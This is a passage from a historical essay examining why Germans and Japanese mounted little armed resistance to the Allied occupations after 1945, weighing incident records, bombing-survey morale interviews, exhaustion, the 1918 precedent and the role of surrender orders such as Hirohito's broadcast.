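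Roehner himself warns that these figures are not very helpful because they don't show what the offences were. Someone who stole a blanket and someone who shot at a train may count equally. In January 1947 the headquarters of the Eighth Army, the main American force in Japan, reported about a dozen violent cases a month between the Japanese and the 200,000 Allied personnel. If both figures are roughly right, fewer than one offence in a hundred involved violence.

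The Eighth Army had an interest in reporting a low number, but Roehner's list does not suggest that its figure was wildly wrong. For May 1946, one of the months he covers best, Roehner lists around ten attacks on soldiers or the trains carrying them. In February 1948 a single American corps listed fifteen violent acts against its troops, four of them with firearms. Roehner's list is only a sample, so the real numbers were probably higher, perhaps several times higher. Even then, an Allied soldier would have been unlikely to face violence in a year's service.

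The decline in incidents between April and November 1946 is also hard to interpret. The Japanese may have become more used to the occupation, but the Allies were also sending troops home, which left fewer soldiers to rob or assault.

Roehner's individual entries, which are more useful than the totals, show that many of the assaults began when Japanese men saw soldiers with Japanese women. At Yokosuka in May 1946, two men with pistols challenged two marines escorting a woman, and one marine was shot in the shoulder in the struggle. In Gifu the next month, fifteen youths threw rocks at two soldiers out with women.

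The most organised assault on Roehner's list took place in southern Tokyo on 28 April 1946, when about twenty people beat two soldiers with clubs and sticks. American investigators concluded that a "vigilante" group had planned it. They blamed a long build-up of resentment over soldiers' crimes and misconduct, including the sale of emptied and resealed cigarette cartons. The list also includes an attack in August 1946 by sixteen Koreans on three Australians who, according to the first inquiries, had tried to rob them.

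Killings were rare, and those with a known motive had little to do with politics. In December 1945, looters bayoneted an American private who caught them in a warehouse. In August 1946, a man killed an Indian soldier by breaking his neck while stopping him from raping a woman.

There was some real sabotage, much of it in the British Commonwealth zone around Kure and Iwakuni, near Hiroshima. Between 30 April and 7 May 1946, unknown people removed sections of railway track near Iwakuni three times and derailed three trains. Stones hit military trains in several parts of the country, and one stone knocked a Red Cross director unconscious. From August to October, Commonwealth intelligence reported cut or damaged communication wires almost every week.

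In April troops had broken up a gang of wire-cutters that included nine demobilised soldiers. The gang seemed to be stealing copper wire, which was worth money on the black market. Theft cannot explain every case, however. In June somebody cut three metres of telephone line leading to the control tower at Iwakuni airfield and threw the piece into a canal.

The list also includes a front-page *New York Times* story of 30 April 1946, which reported that a group led by Hideo Tokayama had planned to assassinate MacArthur. Two months earlier, the *Daily Express* in London had reported a plot against his headquarters by the Black Dragon, an ultranationalist society. Roehner gives no outcome for either case, so it is unclear whether the plotters had the means to act or had only talked.

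He calls the whole list "very provisional", and some incidents appear twice. The beating of 28 April 1946 is probably one of them, since the list includes a very similar attack in the same part of Tokyo under 2 May, the date of a newspaper report.

### What the censors hid

The Japanese public heard little of this at the time. SCAP's censors banned criticism of the occupation forces, and newspapers could not openly report crimes by Allied soldiers. Roehner (2009), in *Relations Between Allied Forces and the Population of Japan*, describes controls that also covered films, books, private letters and telephone calls. He points out that the volume on police and public safety in SCAP's own history omits the clashes with the population and the Japanese whom sentries shot near American bases. His earlier list also includes such shootings in the Commonwealth zone. In May 1946 a sentry at Kure killed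 a man whose package turned out to contain blankets, and in July another sentry there fired on a rowing boat and hit two women.

Roehner argues that most historians have repeated SCAP's version ever since, because both the Allies and Japan's rulers preferred an occupation without incidents. He is persuasive about the motive, but he puts the number of serious incidents in American military statistics at "several hundred", which is at most two or three a week over almost seven years.

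Even if censors kept attacks out of the newspapers, the army under attack would have known about them. Much of Roehner's evidence comes from internal intelligence reports, written by people who had every reason to warn their commanders of an insurgency. The reports mostly describe fights, stones and missing wire. Roehner could not find most of the Eighth Army's periodic reports or the investigations of fires in occupied buildings, so the record may omit some arson and railway sabotage. As in Germany, though, it is unlikely to omit a whole campaign.

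The crimes that censors hid also help explain the violence. In July 1946, after three unidentified American soldiers beat a man in Tokyo, about fifty people gathered and threw stones at every soldier they saw. Army intelligence commented that "this type of reaction may be expected if our soldiers continue assaulting Japanese."

Most of the recorded violence is better described as friction than as resistance. The men who attacked soldiers over women or swindles were angry about how the occupiers behaved, and there is little sign that they were trying to end the occupation. Whoever derailed the trains at Iwakuni may well have been resisting the occupation itself, and so may some of the wire-cutters. But they seem to have acted locally, and nobody organised their sabotage into a campaign.

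## The case for total defeat and exhaustion

Perhaps nobody organised a resistance campaign because everyone could see that the war was lost and that more fighting would serve no purpose. The governments that had promised victory had brought ruin, so few people were willing to die for them. The survivors also lacked the strength, spare time and young men that a guerrilla war needs.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. An exhausted nation can still refuse to believe that it lost, and someone who is sure that his side has lost may still be fit enough to lay a mine. The argument is strongest where all the claims hold, and Germany came closer to that than Japan did.

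In Edelstein's milder version of the argument, occupations are more likely to succeed in countries devastated by war because people there can see that they need help to rebuild. He counts the war-weary Germans and Japanese among such people. Moore, an American officer, goes further in *German Failure to Resist Post World War II Reconstruction*, arguing that defeat destroyed Nazism as a belief. The Nazis had taught Germans that they were a master race, so losing to people they had called inferior refuted the doctrine and left Germans thinking about their own survival rather than the state's.

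Moore's evidence includes the wave of suicides at the end of the war. More than 500 people killed themselves in the town of Grünberg in the two weeks after Soviet troops arrived. But his examples come from the east, where people had good reason to fear the Red Army whatever they thought of Hitler, so the suicides are poor evidence that a belief had collapsed.

### What the war had cost

The German housing figures in the table below come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American inquiry into the air war. The air-raid deaths come from two of its other reports, *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) and the *U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey Summary Report* (1946). The remaining figures are rounded estimates, and historians still disagree about several of them, especially the number of German military dead.

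| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Military deaths | 4 to 5.3 million | About 2.3 million, including the war in China |
| Civilian deaths in air raids | About 305,000 | About 330,000 |
| Housing | 3.6 million dwellings destroyed or badly damaged, a fifth of the total | About 3 million houses destroyed |
| Uprooted civilians | 7.5 million homeless; about 12 million fled or expelled from the east by 1950 | More than 8.5 million evacuated from the cities |
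| Servicemen captured or stranded abroad | About 11 million prisoners | About 3.5 million overseas |

The German army suffered many of its losses very late in the war. Moore, citing the historian Richard Bessel, reports that more than 450,000 German soldiers were killed in January 1945 alone. In Japan, the authorities themselves demolished about 614,000 houses to make firebreaks, often giving residents a week or less to leave. More than 3.5 million people lost their homes this way.

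The prisoners matter most for explaining the lack of resistance, because in the summer of 1945 most of the Germans who knew how to handle explosives or lead a patrol were in Allied camps. When the bombing survey's staff drew names from ration and registration lists in 26 western German towns, men made up only about 28 percent of the people aged 20 to 45, the age group from which guerrilla movements usually recruit.

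Japan was less short of men than Germany. About half of its servicemen were on the home islands at the surrender, and the government demobilized them within a few months. They had not recently lost a battle on Japanese soil, and many had never fought the Americans. Even if a lack of trained young men prevented resistance in Germany in 1945, the absence of resistance in Japan must have had another cause.

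### Asking the defeated how they felt

The bombing survey also tried to measure exhaustion directly. In June and July 1945 its staff interviewed 3,711 civilians in 34 towns in the American, British and French zones. They asked a fixed list of questions but let people answer freely. They asked a third of the sample, all from bombed places, about air raids early in the interview. With the rest, they did not mention bombing until near the end, so that people would not guess the purpose of the interview.

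When asked whether they had ever reached a point during the war where they simply did not want to go on with it, 58 percent of respondents said they had, and another 13 percent said they had never wanted the war. More than half had been ready to accept unconditional surrender before the end. About three-quarters said that by the beginning of 1944 they had thought the war was lost.

The answers also partly support the claim that failure had discredited the regime. Among Germans who distinguished between their political and military leaders, nine in ten called the politicians incompetent, but only one in three judged the generals as harshly. A resistance led by respected army officers might therefore have attracted more support than one led by Himmler and Bormann.

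The Japanese study, *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), draws on about 3,150 interviews from November and December 1945. Most people said they had come to doubt victory, and the air attacks were the reason they gave most often. One machinist said he had felt "as if we were fighting machinery with bamboo". People had also stopped trusting one another. The survey's staff concluded that the Japanese could not organise a revolt against their government because each person was absorbed in looking after himself, and the search for food left little time for politics.

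But the Japanese answers fit the exhaustion argument less well than the German ones. About 28 percent said they had never been willing to quit, and 26 percent had not been certain of defeat until the emperor announced it, even though air raids had already burned out much of Japan's largest cities. When asked how they had felt at the news, 30 percent reported regret, misery or disappointment, and only 22 percent reported relief or happiness.

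In both countries, a large minority said they had been willing to carry on. In Germany, 29 percent had never wanted to give up or had recovered the will to fight. Even if only a small fraction of them meant it, that fraction would have far outnumbered Prützmann's recruits. The exhaustion of the majority therefore cannot by itself explain why there was no insurgency.

### How far to trust the answers

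The respondents were defeated people answering the victor's interviewers. The German report acknowledges that its figures for war-weariness may be too high, because people would have liked Americans to believe they had not been committed to the war. The Japanese report acknowledges that respondents probably aimed to please, but argues that most questions had no answer that would please an American more than any other. That can hardly be true of a question about whether someone had wanted to stop fighting America.

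Someone living on rations might well have hesitated to give a defiant answer, given how the interviews were arranged. In Germany, local teachers, rationing officials or policemen made the appointments. In Japan, an American officer called on each person, usually with a municipal or rationing official whose lists had supplied the name.

Both samples also left out the people most likely to fight. The Japanese study excluded anyone who had served in the armed forces during the war with the Allies, and most of the German soldiers were still in the camps. Respondents were also recalling, after the defeat, when they had first expected it, and they could easily have remembered expecting it earlier than they did.

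Memory and sampling could produce large errors. The survey estimated from its Japanese interviews that air raids had killed about 900,000 people, nearly three times the figure it derived from official records.

Documents from before the surrenders are better evidence, since nobody wrote them to please the Allies. In March 1944 the Nazi security service in Munich reported that people commonly said somebody should put an end to it. A secret report by Japan's "thought police", dated 10 July 1945, described "an alarming antipathy to the war and listlessness" among the public after the loss of Okinawa. These documents show that people really were weary, even though the exact percentages are not very reliable.

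The effect of weariness on people's behavior is less clear. By early 1944 most Germans thought the war was lost, if their answers to the survey are at all accurate, yet they kept working and fighting for more than a year. The survey's staff thought that the apathy caused by the heaviest bombing had made people easier for the Nazi regime to control. If so, exhausted people tended to obey whoever was in charge, and in May 1945 that was the Allies. Exhaustion would then explain why Germans did not rebel against the occupiers, but only once the Allies had replaced the government that was telling them to fight.

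### Bombed towns and idle teenagers

Differences within Germany give the argument some further support. An Allied report found that heavily bombed towns were more cooperative than undamaged ones, as one would expect if ruin takes away the will to resist. But their cooperation may have had other causes. The heavily bombed places were mostly large industrial cities, where the Nazis had usually been weaker before 1933 than in small Protestant towns. People in the bombed cities also depended on the occupiers to restore water and transport.

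The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found a much smaller difference between bombed and unbombed towns: 57 percent of people in bombed towns said they had been willing to accept unconditional surrender, against 51 percent in unbombed ones. Morale dropped most between unbombed towns and lightly bombed ones, and it was no lower in the most heavily bombed towns than in others of the same size. The survey's staff argued that the comparison understated the effect of bombing, because evacuees and air-raid alarms had spread fear everywhere. That is plausible, but it also means that the damage to a person's own town was a poor guide to whether that person wanted to continue the war.

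Teenagers made up the largest share of those who did resist, which is probably the best evidence that lack of time kept adults from resisting. With the schools shut and the Hitler Youth dissolved, teenagers had free time, and most had no family to feed. An adult who spent the day queueing, clearing rubble and looking for missing relatives had less opportunity to cut telephone wires. But these teenagers had spent their whole school lives under Nazism, and few had seen much of the front. The survey found that committed Nazis of any age kept higher morale to the end than other Germans did, although they were just as exposed to the bombs. Belief may therefore explain the teenagers' resistance just as well as free time does.

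### Ruined countries that fought on

People in other ruined countries did take up arms. Greeks suffered a famine in the winter of 1941–42, built one of the larger resistance movements in occupied Europe, and then fought a civil war until 1949. In northern Vietnam, a famine in 1944–45 killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and the Communist-led Viet Minh won followers by leading raids on rice stores. The Ukrainian nationalists who fought Soviet rule after 1945 lived in villages that two armies had already passed through. Hunger and ruin can push people to join an armed movement that offers them food, protection or revenge.

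A defender of the exhaustion argument can reply that the Greeks and the Viet Minh had a realistic hope of winning, which Germans and Japanese lacked in the autumn of 1945. This is a fair answer, but it attributes the lack of resistance to hopelessness more than to tiredness. Whether a population fights may then depend more on its chances of winning than on how tired it is.

Tiredness also wears off, and the first relief at the end of the war faded quickly. In the June interviews, 24 percent of Germans gave the end of the bombing as their main reason for viewing the occupation favourably, compared with 12 percent in July. The drop may be partly due to chance, since the two samples contained different people, but this gratitude was unlikely to last for years.

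Most German prisoners held by the Western Allies were free by the end of 1946, and nearly all the rest by the end of 1948. By 1946–47 the veterans' groups that Biddiscombe describes had both trained men and the beginnings of an organisation, but they still mounted no armed campaign.

### Germany after 1918

Germany had also lost a war in 1918, after some two million military deaths and years of hunger under an Allied blockade. But its armies were still on French and Belgian soil at the armistice. The soldiers marched home under their own officers, and many carried their weapons. Friedrich Ebert, the head of the new government, told returning troops in Berlin that no enemy had overcome them.

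Violence began in Germany in the winter of 1918–19, almost immediately after the armistice. Several hundred thousand men joined the Freikorps, volunteer units that fought Communists in German cities and Poles and Bolsheviks on the eastern borders. By one contemporary count, right-wing killers committed more than 350 political murders by the middle of 1922. Germans were hungry that first winter and influenza was still spreading, so general exhaustion did not prevent the violence. The fighters had come home armed, and many of them did not accept that the army had lost. In 1945, by contrast, the Allies had put such men in camps and driven tanks through their home towns.

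That comparison supports the case for total defeat, but the Rhineland occupation complicates it. From December 1918 Allied troops occupied the land west of the Rhine and several bridgeheads across it, and for four years they met little violence. The Freikorps mostly fought other enemies. Total defeat cannot have been necessary for a quiet occupation, because these Germans had not been overrun and had armed countrymen across the river. However, the Rhineland occupiers asked for less. Edelstein classes theirs as a "security occupation", meant to keep Germany from becoming a threat again and not to remake its politics.

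The quiet ended in January 1923, when France and Belgium sent troops into the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, to collect unpaid reparations. The German government called for passive resistance and paid the strikers. Miners and railwaymen stopped work, and people in the occupied Rhineland joined in. Small groups blew up railway lines. French soldiers shot demonstrators and executed a saboteur, Albert Leo Schlageter, who became a nationalist hero. About 130 Germans had died by the time the government called off the campaign in September.

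Four years had been enough for the population to recover the energy to resist, so the Ruhr puts a rough limit on how long exhaustion alone could have kept Germans from trying. It does not show how soon they would have fought of their own accord, because the invasion was a new grievance and a German government was now organising and paying for the resistance.

On that evidence, exhaustion and the absence of so many men probably explain much of the lack of resistance in Germany from the surrender until late 1946, and visible defeat probably helps explain it for somewhat longer. These factors explain less in Japan, where millions of soldiers were at home and a quarter of civilians had not been sure their country would lose. By the summer of 1949, as much time had passed since Germany's surrender as between the 1918 armistice and the march into the Ruhr. Most of the surviving prisoners had returned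 and the Western armies were still there, but no German government was asking people to resist them, as one had in 1923.

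## The case for surrender orders from a recognised authority

In 1945 the leaders whom German and Japanese soldiers had been obeying told them to stop fighting. One explanation of why so little resistance followed relies mainly on these orders. Germans had resisted an occupier in 1923, when their government asked them to.

On this view, armed people belong to units and follow orders, so they stop fighting when someone whose authority they accept tells them to, rather than each judging whether the war is lost. Some will probably fight on if the order does not reach them, or if they doubt that it is genuine or suspect that the enemy extracted it by force. The explanation therefore predicts the most resistance where the old leadership has disappeared or lost its authority.

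### Why a victor needs someone who can surrender

Paul Kecskemeti, a social scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the air force, wrote the classic study of the subject, *Strategic Surrender*. Amrine (1958), in a review of the same title, summarises its reasoning. A surrender is an agreement to "dispense with a last round of fighting". The loser gives up its remaining ability to fight in order to avoid the losses of the final battles. The winner accepts because it would suffer losses in those battles too, so even a badly beaten country has something to bargain with.

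Kecskemeti distinguished a tactical surrender, in which a surrounded or starving unit gives up, from a strategic one, which ends the whole war. A strategic surrender requires someone on the losing side who can deliver it. This is partly why he criticised the demand for unconditional surrender. A victor who refuses to deal with the enemy's leaders and waits for them to fall is in effect hoping for a power vacuum, in which nobody has the authority to surrender.

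A surrender order therefore matters most when the loser still has large forces that will obey it. By that measure, an order mattered much more in Japan than in Germany. Time's *The Surrender Job for an Emperor* counted at least 2.5 million undefeated troops on Japanese soil in August 1945.

*Unconditional Surrender, Demobilization, and the Atomic Bomb* (Pearlman, 1996) reports that American army officers feared an invasion would destroy the central government in Tokyo and leave nobody with firm authority over the remaining Japanese forces. One officer asked the joint war planners whether the Americans could cope with several million Japanese still under arms. The army wanted to keep the emperor largely because he could make its own task easier.

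*Ending the Asia-Pacific War* describes a policy paper in which the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reaffirmed unconditional surrender as the legal basis for remaking Japan, but doubted that any Japanese government would agree to it. American officials also disagreed about what part the emperor should play in the surrender. Drafts of the surrender document in the US State Department's *SWNCC 21 Series* differ over whether he should surrender in person or leave it to his high command.

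### The emperor's decision

The Allied reply of 11 August 1945, reprinted in ibiblio's *Japan Surrenders*, required the emperor to command all Japanese forces, "wherever located", to stop fighting and hand over their arms. This was the order that mattered most to the Allies, and they could hardly ask the emperor to sign it while announcing that they would depose him.

Japan's leaders argued for three days over whether the reply protected the throne. In its translation, the Foreign Ministry softened the phrase that made the emperor "subject to" the Supreme Commander, while the army produced a harsher version of its own. Shoji's *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War* shows that reports from neutral countries helped settle the argument. On 13 August a telegram arrived from the Japanese minister in Sweden, citing local press reports that the Americans had overcome Soviet and other opposition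 to keeping the imperial system. The day before, the emperor had told the worried army minister, Korechika Anami, that he had "conclusive proof", though he does not seem to have said what it was.

Shoji quotes Kecskemeti's remark that a loser may quit because he feels his "core values" will survive even if the winner gets his way completely. In June the Japanese government had narrowed its stated war aims to defending the home islands and preserving the "national polity", which meant above all the imperial house. By August many of its members could tell themselves that surrender would preserve the polity better than battle would. Shuster and Shimodaira (2020) conclude in *Conditional Surrender*, as Trevett does, that the surrender was in effect conditional.

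Normally the emperor approved what his ministers had agreed. This time they could not agree, and the prime minister twice arranged for him to speak, in the early hours of 10 August and on 14 August. The second time, he told them to accept the Allied reply. Anami and the other senior generals then signed a pledge that the army would follow his decision. Without it, the emperor would have had to rely on officers whose chiefs had been arguing for another battle.

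### A coup with a forged order

A group of younger officers tried to prevent the surrender that night. Their leader, Major Kenji Hatanaka, went to Lieutenant General Takeshi Mori, commander of the Imperial Guards division, and shot him when he would not help. The plotters put Mori's seal on a forged order, and guardsmen acting on it occupied the palace grounds and cut the telephone lines. Air Force Magazine's *Hirohito's "Jewel Voice Broadcast"* (2012) describes how the die-hards tried to seize the recording that the emperor had just made for the radio. They searched for hours but did not find it, because a chamberlain had locked it in a small safe. Other soldiers went to kill the prime minister, found that he had left, and burned his house down.

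General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the army in the Tokyo region, reached the palace around dawn, told the guards' officers that their orders were false and sent the men back to barracks. Anami, who had known that something was being planned but had refused to lead the revolt, killed himself that morning. Hatanaka shot himself about an hour before the broadcast.

The coup is often cited as proof that the surrender nearly failed, but it is also good evidence of why soldiers obeyed. The guardsmen who seized the palace thought their general had ordered it, and they left when a more senior general told them otherwise. The plotters did not deny the emperor's right to command. They claimed that weak advisers had misled him, and that a loyal officer should therefore save him from his own decision. Officers who revered the emperor could therefore take either side, and it took generals like Tanaka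 to turn his wish into orders that a regiment would carry out.

### The broadcast and the second rescript

At noon on 15 August people gathered around radios to hear the emperor, whose voice had never been broadcast before. Many could not follow him because the recording was scratchy and, as Japan Society's *Emperor's surrender statement* explains, emperors used an elevated language that ordinary people found hard to understand. Hirohito (1945), in *Imperial Rescript on the Termination of the War*, never used the word "surrender". He said that his government had accepted the Allies' joint declaration, that the war had gone "not necessarily to Japan's advantage", and that the enemy had a new and most cruel bomb. Some listeners thought at first that he was urging them to fight harder.

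An announcer then read the text again in a clearer voice. According to the National Archives of Japan's *The Imperial rescript ending the War*, in a notice that followed, the cabinet said that the decision was the emperor's own and warned against internal strife and rash acts. The emperor had also warned against "outbursts of emotion" and said that he had been able to preserve the structure of the imperial state. That assurance answered in advance the main argument a rebel officer could use.

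Two days later Hirohito issued a second rescript, addressed to the armed forces. It did not mention the atomic bomb and gave the Soviet Union's entry into the war as the reason for making peace. Historians who think that Soviet entry decided the surrender often point to this text. But Hirohito may have chosen this reason as much to suit his audience as to explain his decision. A general in China whose army had not lost a battle that year had little reason to surrender because of a bomb on Hiroshima, whereas a Soviet army was already breaking through in Manchuria. The emperor also assured his soldiers that their fighting spirit was as high as ever, so they could stop fighting without admitting defeat.

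The form of the order also mattered. The Associated Press noted in a report of 18 August, *Rescript Issued* (Evening Star, 1945), that a rescript carried more weight than the ordinary cease-fire order the forces had already received.

### Getting the order to armies abroad

Many of the 3.5 million Japanese servicemen overseas had commanders who objected to the surrender. General Yasuji Okamura in China and Field Marshal Hisaichi Terauchi in South-East Asia had protested to Tokyo against accepting the Allied terms. Troops could dismiss a radio message as a trick, or as the work of the advisers whom the plotters had blamed. So on 17 August three princes of the imperial family set out by air to deliver the emperor's wishes in person: Takeda to Manchuria and Korea, Asaka to China, and Kan'in to Saigon and Singapore. The emperor also made Prince Higashikuni prime minister. Soldiers had reason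 to listen to him both as a member of the imperial family and as an army general.

Japanese commanders obeyed the order to surrender. In China, about a million men under Okamura gave up their weapons to a Nationalist army they had routed in a major offensive the year before. This is probably the best evidence from either country that orders were important. Okamura's soldiers had food, arms and an intact command, so exhaustion and visible defeat don't explain their surrender very well. But they were cut off from home, and most of them could get back only by surrendering.

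News of the surrender spread more slowly among armies that had broken up. A press report of 18 August in the Papers Past newspaper archive describes scattered fighting in the mountains of northern Luzon, in the Philippines, even after American aircraft had dropped leaflets with the emperor's appeal. American officers regarded Luzon as a test of whether Japanese troops would obey it. The Japanese commander there, General Tomoyuki Yamashita, came down from the mountains on 2 September, and most of the men who could still be reached followed, accepting from him the news they had not accepted from American leaflets.

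On 2 September 1945, the Japanese delegates signed the surrender aboard the *Missouri*. They commanded "the Japanese people" as well as the armed forces to cease hostilities, according to the text reproduced in DocsTeach's *Instrument of Surrender*. German generals had no power to give their own civilians such an order.

### The revolts of August

The Japanese government was not confident that it could control its own forces. Trevett recounts that when the Americans announced that their first troops would arrive on 23 August, the Japanese asked for more time to restrain them. A British despatch in The Gazette records that Japanese fighters shot at the delegation flying out to arrange the surrender. The delegation took precautions against another attack on its way home.

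Vice Admiral Matome Ugaki, who commanded the suicide air units in the south-west, took off on a last attack a few hours after the emperor's broadcast, reasoning that he had not yet received a formal order to stop. According to a crewman's account on Kamikaze Images, Ugaki told the 22 airmen waiting at the field that they need not all go, but they all asked to join him. The crewman had been too busy to hear the broadcast. None of the aircraft is known to have hit an Allied ship.

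*A Divine Nation Does Not Surrender!*, a Japanese study of the Atsugi revolt, calls it the largest act of open opposition to the surrender. It began on 16 August at the airfield where MacArthur would land two weeks later. Captain Yasuna Kozono, commander of the navy's 302nd Air Group, announced that he would go on fighting, and his pilots dropped leaflets over Tokyo and elsewhere urging people to join him. The navy sent senior officers to reason with him, and the emperor's brother Prince Takamatsu, a naval captain, appealed to the unit. Kozono, who had malaria, became delirious, and on 21 August naval doctors sedated him and took him to hospital. Some of his pilots flew to other airfields to seek support, found none, and gave up by the 23rd. Mechanics removed the propellers from the remaining aircraft.

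The next day, in the western city of Matsue, about forty young nationalists burned down the prefectural office and attacked the newspaper, the post office and a power station. One resident died. The group went on to the radio station, where the staff refused to broadcast its appeal, and then surrendered to the police.

These rebels had the things that were lacking according to the exhaustion argument. Kozono commanded trained men and working aircraft, and the Matsue group was young, fit and willing. But they could not get anyone to join them, partly because they were asking soldiers to disobey an order that everybody had heard at the same moment. An officer who admired Kozono would still have known that his own superiors and most of his men had accepted the broadcast, and that he would probably be fighting alone. Such an order can discourage resistance even among people who care little about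 the person giving it.

### How much was the emperor's doing?

Trevett makes the boldest claim for the emperor, arguing that MacArthur prevented what could have been the largest insurgency in history by leaving Hirohito in place and issuing orders through him, and that a trial would have led to years of fighting. In 1946 MacArthur similarly warned Washington that he would need at least a million more troops if the Allies arrested the emperor. They never did, so neither prediction was tested. An essay by the Association for Asian Studies points out that MacArthur surely knew how badly the government wanted to bring soldiers home, so his figure is better evidence of what would persuade Washington than of what the Japanese would have done.

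The same essay cites a less friendly witness, W. Macmahon Ball, an Australian diplomat on the Allied council in Tokyo. He suspected that the Japanese were complying outwardly while resisting in spirit, and that the emperor was part of this strategy. Yet he thought the "extraordinary smoothness" of the occupation came ultimately from the emperor's will.

The bombing survey's interviews give Ball some support. For the quarter of Japanese civilians who had not been sure of defeat before the emperor spoke, the broadcast was news as well as a command, and the two effects are hard to separate. Someone who went home on 15 August may have acted out of loyalty to the emperor, or because he had just learned that the war was over and that the state would no longer feed or arm anyone who fought. He could have learned this from a speaker other than the emperor.

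Many civilians also wanted the war to end, so the order was easy for them to obey. It probably made the greatest difference among officers, who had the means to continue fighting and had been preparing to do so. If the coup had succeeded, those officers would have led an army against the American landing, and any later resistance would have developed from that battle.

### Hitler's successor

Germany had nobody comparable. Hitler killed himself in his Berlin bunker on 30 April 1945. He had named Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, as president and supreme commander. Dönitz learned of his appointment that evening, in a telegram that did not mention Hitler's death. Late on 1 May, Hamburg radio announced that Hitler had fallen at his command post, fighting Bolshevism to his last breath.

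There was a practical reason to lie about how Hitler died. Every German soldier had sworn an oath to him personally, and a leader who killed himself could be said to have deserted his men. General Helmuth Weidling, who surrendered Berlin on 2 May, in effect told his soldiers that the Führer had abandoned them, so they need not fight on. Dönitz instead said that Hitler had died fighting, and informed the armed forces that their oath now bound them to him as Hitler's successor.

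Some officers took their oath to Hitler very seriously. In northern Italy, German generals had arranged a surrender in the last days of April, and their superior, Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, dismissed the commander responsible. Kesselring approved the same surrender early on 2 May, after he learned that Hitler was dead. The military position had hardly changed in two days, but the man he had sworn to obey could no longer forbid the surrender.

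Dönitz wanted to delay surrender in the east so that soldiers and refugees could escape westwards, and his forces kept fighting the Soviet army while surrendering quite readily to the British and Americans. Amrine repeats Kecskemeti's estimate that two and a half to three million people got away during Dönitz's short tenure. Kecskemeti took this as proof that even Germany still had something to gain by how it surrendered, though of the four surrenders he studied (France, Italy, Germany and Japan), he considered Germany's the only truly unconditional one.

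Dönitz's treatment of the Werwolf fitted this policy. On 5 May, after a ceasefire had begun in the north-west, his government broadcast an appeal to Germans under Western occupation to take no part in Werwolf activity, saying it could only harm their own people. The appeal seems to have left out the east, where his armies were still fighting. Goebbels had spent April telling every German that resistance was a duty, so a contrary message from Hitler's successor was useful, although few organised guerrillas were left for Dönitz to call off.

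### Two signings and an arrest

General Alfred Jodl signed the surrender of all German forces at Eisenhower's headquarters in Reims early on 7 May 1945. Stalin objected and demanded a second ceremony in Berlin, where Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel and officers of the navy and air force signed around midnight on 8 May. In 1918 a civilian politician, Matthias Erzberger, had signed the armistice, which helped the generals to blame civilians for the defeat. Nationalist gunmen murdered him three years later. In 1945 all the German signatories were military officers acting for the high command, so no German could plausibly blame civilians again.

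More than 350,000 German troops in Norway obeyed Dönitz's surrender order although they were undefeated, well armed and under firm command. Their general told them bitterly that they were laying down their arms without having lost a battle. These troops are the closest German parallel to Okamura's army in China. German soldiers obeyed less readily where surrender meant Soviet captivity. In Bohemia, large parts of an army group kept moving west for several days after the deadline to avoid it.

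The Western Allies let the Flensburg government exist for two weeks after the surrender and used its high command to pass instructions to German units. On 23 May they summoned Dönitz to a ship in Flensburg harbour, told him his government was dissolved, and arrested him and his ministers. No unit mutinied, and there was no significant public protest. On 5 June the four Allied powers assumed supreme authority. Their declaration stated, correctly after the May arrests, that Germany had no central government capable of keeping order or carrying out their demands.

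### Was a legitimate order unnecessary in Germany?

That declaration described almost exactly the vacuum Kecskemeti warned about, but no insurgency followed. From 23 May 1945, no German with any claim to national authority was telling people to keep the peace. Yet there was less trouble that summer than in the spring, the opposite of what should have happened if a population stays quiet only while its own recognised rulers tell it to.

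Dönitz had only a weak claim to authority. Most civilians had never thought of him as a possible head of state, and by the surrender his government controlled little beyond the area around Flensburg. Germans thought much better of their military leaders than of their politicians, which may have helped him, but there is no sign that the public stayed quiet for his sake. Many civilians in western Germany had already been under occupation for weeks, often after their mayor surrendered the town by hanging out a white sheet.

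Legitimacy may still have mattered in 1945, because a surrender order has to work only once if the victor disarms and imprisons the men who obey it. The garrison in Norway obeyed Dönitz on 8 May and could no longer have fought by the time he was under arrest. Kecskemeti described Germany's surrender as a series of tactical surrenders that added up to a strategic one, and most of them took place before Dönitz took office or without his involvement. The Allies had already destroyed or captured most of the German forces that would otherwise have had to be ordered to surrender. They had not done this in Japan, so the German case is weak evidence about what would have happened there if the emperor had been dead or silent.

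Hitler's death may also have mattered more than Dönitz's succession. Hitler was the one person whose call to resist might have carried real weight with soldiers and committed Nazis, and he would never have withdrawn it. After he died, nobody of comparable standing asked Germans to fight, so they may not have needed an order to stop.

### Surrender orders that did not work

A surrender order can fail when soldiers doubt the authority behind it, as happened in the Philippines in May 1942. General Jonathan Wainwright, the American commander there, surrendered the fortress of Corregidor, but the Japanese made him broadcast a surrender order to every American and Filipino unit in the islands. Many soldiers regarded it as a prisoner's order and fled to the hills. MacArthur, by then in Australia, had told the commander in the south that Wainwright's orders had no validity. Guerrilla forces eventually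 numbered in the tens of thousands, and they helped MacArthur when he returned.

France fits the argument even less well. In June 1940 Marshal Philippe Pétain, the most revered soldier in France and its lawful prime minister, told the French to stop fighting. They did, and for about a year the Germans met little violence. An armed resistance still grew as German demands for forced labour drove young men into hiding and an Allied victory became more likely. It could also look to a rival authority, Charles de Gaulle, who claimed from London to speak for the real France.

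An order from a respected leader could keep a country quiet for a time, but not regardless of what the occupier did. Germans and Japanese had no government in exile broadcasting to them, and no general who, like de Gaulle, had escaped to an ally still in the war. Hirohito had also given his order before any American soldier reached Tokyo, so it was hard to claim that he had spoken as a prisoner, as Filipinos and Americans had claimed of Wainwright.

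### The holdouts

Thousands of Japanese soldiers did not receive the order or did not act on it. Allied forces had bypassed many of them on islands or in jungle, where they had lost touch with headquarters months earlier. Their cases are close to a natural test of what soldiers did without an order they trusted.

| Who | Where | What they knew | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Sakae Oba and 46 men | Saipan | Had heard of the surrender, wanted orders | Surrendered in December 1945 on a Japanese general's written order |
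| Lieutenant Ei Yamaguchi and about 33 men | Peleliu | Did not believe it | A Japanese admiral persuaded them in April 1947 |
| About 20 survivors of a larger group | Anatahan | Thought the leaflets were a trick | Surrendered in June 1951 after letters from home |
| Masashi Ito and Bunzo Minagawa | Guam | Had found leaflets | Woodsmen captured Minagawa in May 1960, and Ito then gave up |
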